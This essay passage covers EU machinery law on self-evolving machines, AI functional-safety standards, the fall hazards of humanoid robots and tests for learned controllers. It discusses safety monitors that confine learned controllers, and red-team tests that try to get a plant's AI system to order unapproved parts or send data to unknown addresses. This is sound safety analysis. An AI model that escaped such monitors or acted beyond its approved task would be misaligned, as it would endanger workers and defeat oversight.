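European law will soon require some of these protections. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that a company builds for its own use as well as those it sells, so a factory whose robots built more robots for the same factory would have to comply. But the Regulation exempts machines designed for military or police purposes or for temporary research use in laboratories, so some early experiments with robots that build robots could fall outside it.

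Several of its requirements bear directly on learned controllers:

- Before selling a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise as that behaviour changes in foreseeable and intended ways.
- The control system of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
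- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. This also applies while the machine is learning.
- Where software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is about to do and why.

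A safety envelope is a natural way to enforce the limit on movement space, but the limit on the task is harder to enforce. A monitor can check whether an arm is loading castings into a particular lathe. If the manufacturer instead defines the task as helping wherever needed in the assembly hall, almost any action would be within it. The requirement is only as strict as the manufacturer's description of the task.

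The logs exist so that a manufacturer can prove to a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. They don't form a shared record of failures, so one plant would not automatically learn from another's near miss.

The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a controller that keeps training on its own recordings. It is less clear whether the term covers a model whose weights stay fixed after delivery, or one with fixed weights that adapts through its record of past observations. Regulators will have to settle this, because the answer determines which machines must meet the extra requirements.

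According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery before sale, and two of them concern machine learning in safety functions. A learned vision system that stops a robot when someone approaches would need this assessment if it counted as self-evolving. A learned controller that only moves the arm, behind a conventional fence and safety controller, would not fall into either category.

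This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learned software out of the safety layer. Under these rules, the most capable AI in a plant might not need outside assessment, because planning production and buying parts aren't safety functions.

Updates raise a similar problem. The Regulation imposes new duties after a "substantial modification", which can be a change to software. A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. A manufacturer that planned monthly retraining from the start would probably not trigger these duties each month, but it would have to cover the retraining in its original risk assessment, before it knew what the later versions would do.

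### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026 and in effect from 27 July, removed most of the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A machine with AI in a safety function would otherwise have had to meet the technical requirements of both. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including quality management and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

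KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

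For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will therefore work under the Regulation's own clauses on self-evolving behaviour, without the more detailed AI requirements. EUROGIP adds that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. The general safety requirements still apply, but manufacturers and inspectors will have to decide for themselves what many of the rules mean for a neural network.

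### Standards for AI in safety functions

Engineers have had little to guide them on this. TR 5469 observes that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers a way to sort uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The examples in the table are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
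| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A learned vision system that stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | Software that reports signs of wear in a brake |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps write the monitor's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A controller that often runs into the limits of its envelope |
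| D | Kept so separate that it has no effect on the safety function | Software on another computer that writes production reports |

One ISO/IEC example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. A learned arm controller behind a monitor will usually belong in level C rather than level D, even though the monitor works independently.

TR 5469 also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods can establish the required safety properties. A single system can contain components from several classes. The ordinary software libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

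This scheme supports using a simple monitor, because engineers can develop the monitor by existing methods and leave the Class III model outside the safety function. The scheme is much less useful to a company that wants a learned system to decide when a person is in danger.

TR 5469 only gives guidance. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed a comment period on a draft of it in April 2026. Until TS 22440 is finished, two competent engineers could reach different conclusions about the same learned safety function and have no agreed requirements to settle the disagreement.

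### Robots that fall when the power is cut

When the power is cut, brakes hold a fenced robot arm still. But a walking robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

Suppose a 70-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. The energy released is

$$E = mgh = 70 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 550 \text{ joules}$$

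A 10-kilogram casting would have to drop 5.6 metres to release as much energy as the robot's fall. A robot half the height with the same proportions would weigh an eighth as much and drop half as far, so its fall would release a sixteenth of the energy. People who have stood safely beside small humanoids may therefore underestimate the danger of large ones.

Brooks also warns about the motors, which put large amounts of energy into the legs of today's humanoids to keep them balanced. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs can swing fast and hit anyone nearby. He calculates that doubling a robot's size multiplies this energy by at least eight. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. A robot 1.7 metres tall that toppled over stiffly would reach about 1.7 metres, so his distance leaves some room for a stumble or a flailing leg. Brooks is an experienced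 roboticist and says he was once far too close to a humanoid when it fell, but the 3 metres is a rule of thumb, not a measured limit.

The usual stop rules fit such machines poorly. Under the Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not lead to a hazard, and a machine must be stable enough not to overturn. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a humanoid could kneel or sit down before its motors switch off.

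But to kneel, the robot needs power, working sensors and balance software for another second or two. Brooks thinks the large humanoid companies have added reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to older balancing methods. If the learned software also has to lower the robot safely, the backup is no longer simple or independent of the learned controller. The most convincing part of the argument for a safety envelope then no longer holds, and the balance software may become a learned safety function that needs outside assessment.

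Safety standards are only beginning to address robots that actively control their balance. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that balance actively. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements could still change. The planned European version, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal, so a humanoid in a foundry might need further rules.

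Plants can use humanoids without waiting for the standard if they keep people away from the robots. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from the maker of the humanoid Digit, wrote that regulators already accept humanoids in physically separate cells. The commenter gave 24 months, or September 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its cell in a factory. Brooks was unconvinced. A fence solves most of the safety problem but removes much of the reason to buy a robot that can walk through spaces built for people. Wheels, which Brooks expects many makers to use, help only if the base is wide enough to keep the robot upright without power.

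### What would show that the practice transfers

Deaths are too rare to settle the matter soon. At the rough US figure of 0.6 deaths a year per 100,000 robots, the $3/n$ rule for rare faults means that robots with learned controllers would need

$$\frac{3}{0.6/100{,}000} = 500{,}000$$

robot-years without a death to support a claim that they are no more dangerous. That is 10,000 robots working for 50 years. By then the controllers would have changed many times. Faster evidence would have to come from tests and near misses:

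- Engineers replace the learned controller with software that deliberately tries to break the limits, in a cell with dummies instead of people. At ten attempts a minute, they could make 30,000 in 50 hours. If none succeeded, they could claim that fewer than one such attempt in 10,000 would. This result would remain valid after the controller was retrained, as long as the robot, its loads and the monitor stayed the same.
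- Plants publish how often their monitors step in, for each version of the controller. A rate that stayed low through many updates and changes of product would be good evidence. If many robots ran into their limits on the same day after an update, harm would no longer be local.
- Makers of walking robots cut the power at random moments, including on slopes and with a full load, and publish how far each robot falls and how hard it hits. A planned kneel should also work with a failed sensor or motor.
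- Independent testers try to get a plant's AI system to order unapproved parts, build an unapproved product or send data to an unknown address. The share of attempts that succeed would measure the risk an envelope leaves out.
- Regulators collect near misses from many plants and pass on warnings within days. The Machinery Regulation has EU countries report accidents and serious close calls only every five years, in which time a controller retrained monthly would go through 60 versions.

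Good results from the first test would show that existing practice still protects people from a fenced arm with a learned controller, but they would not be a reason to let the same controller choose what the plant builds.
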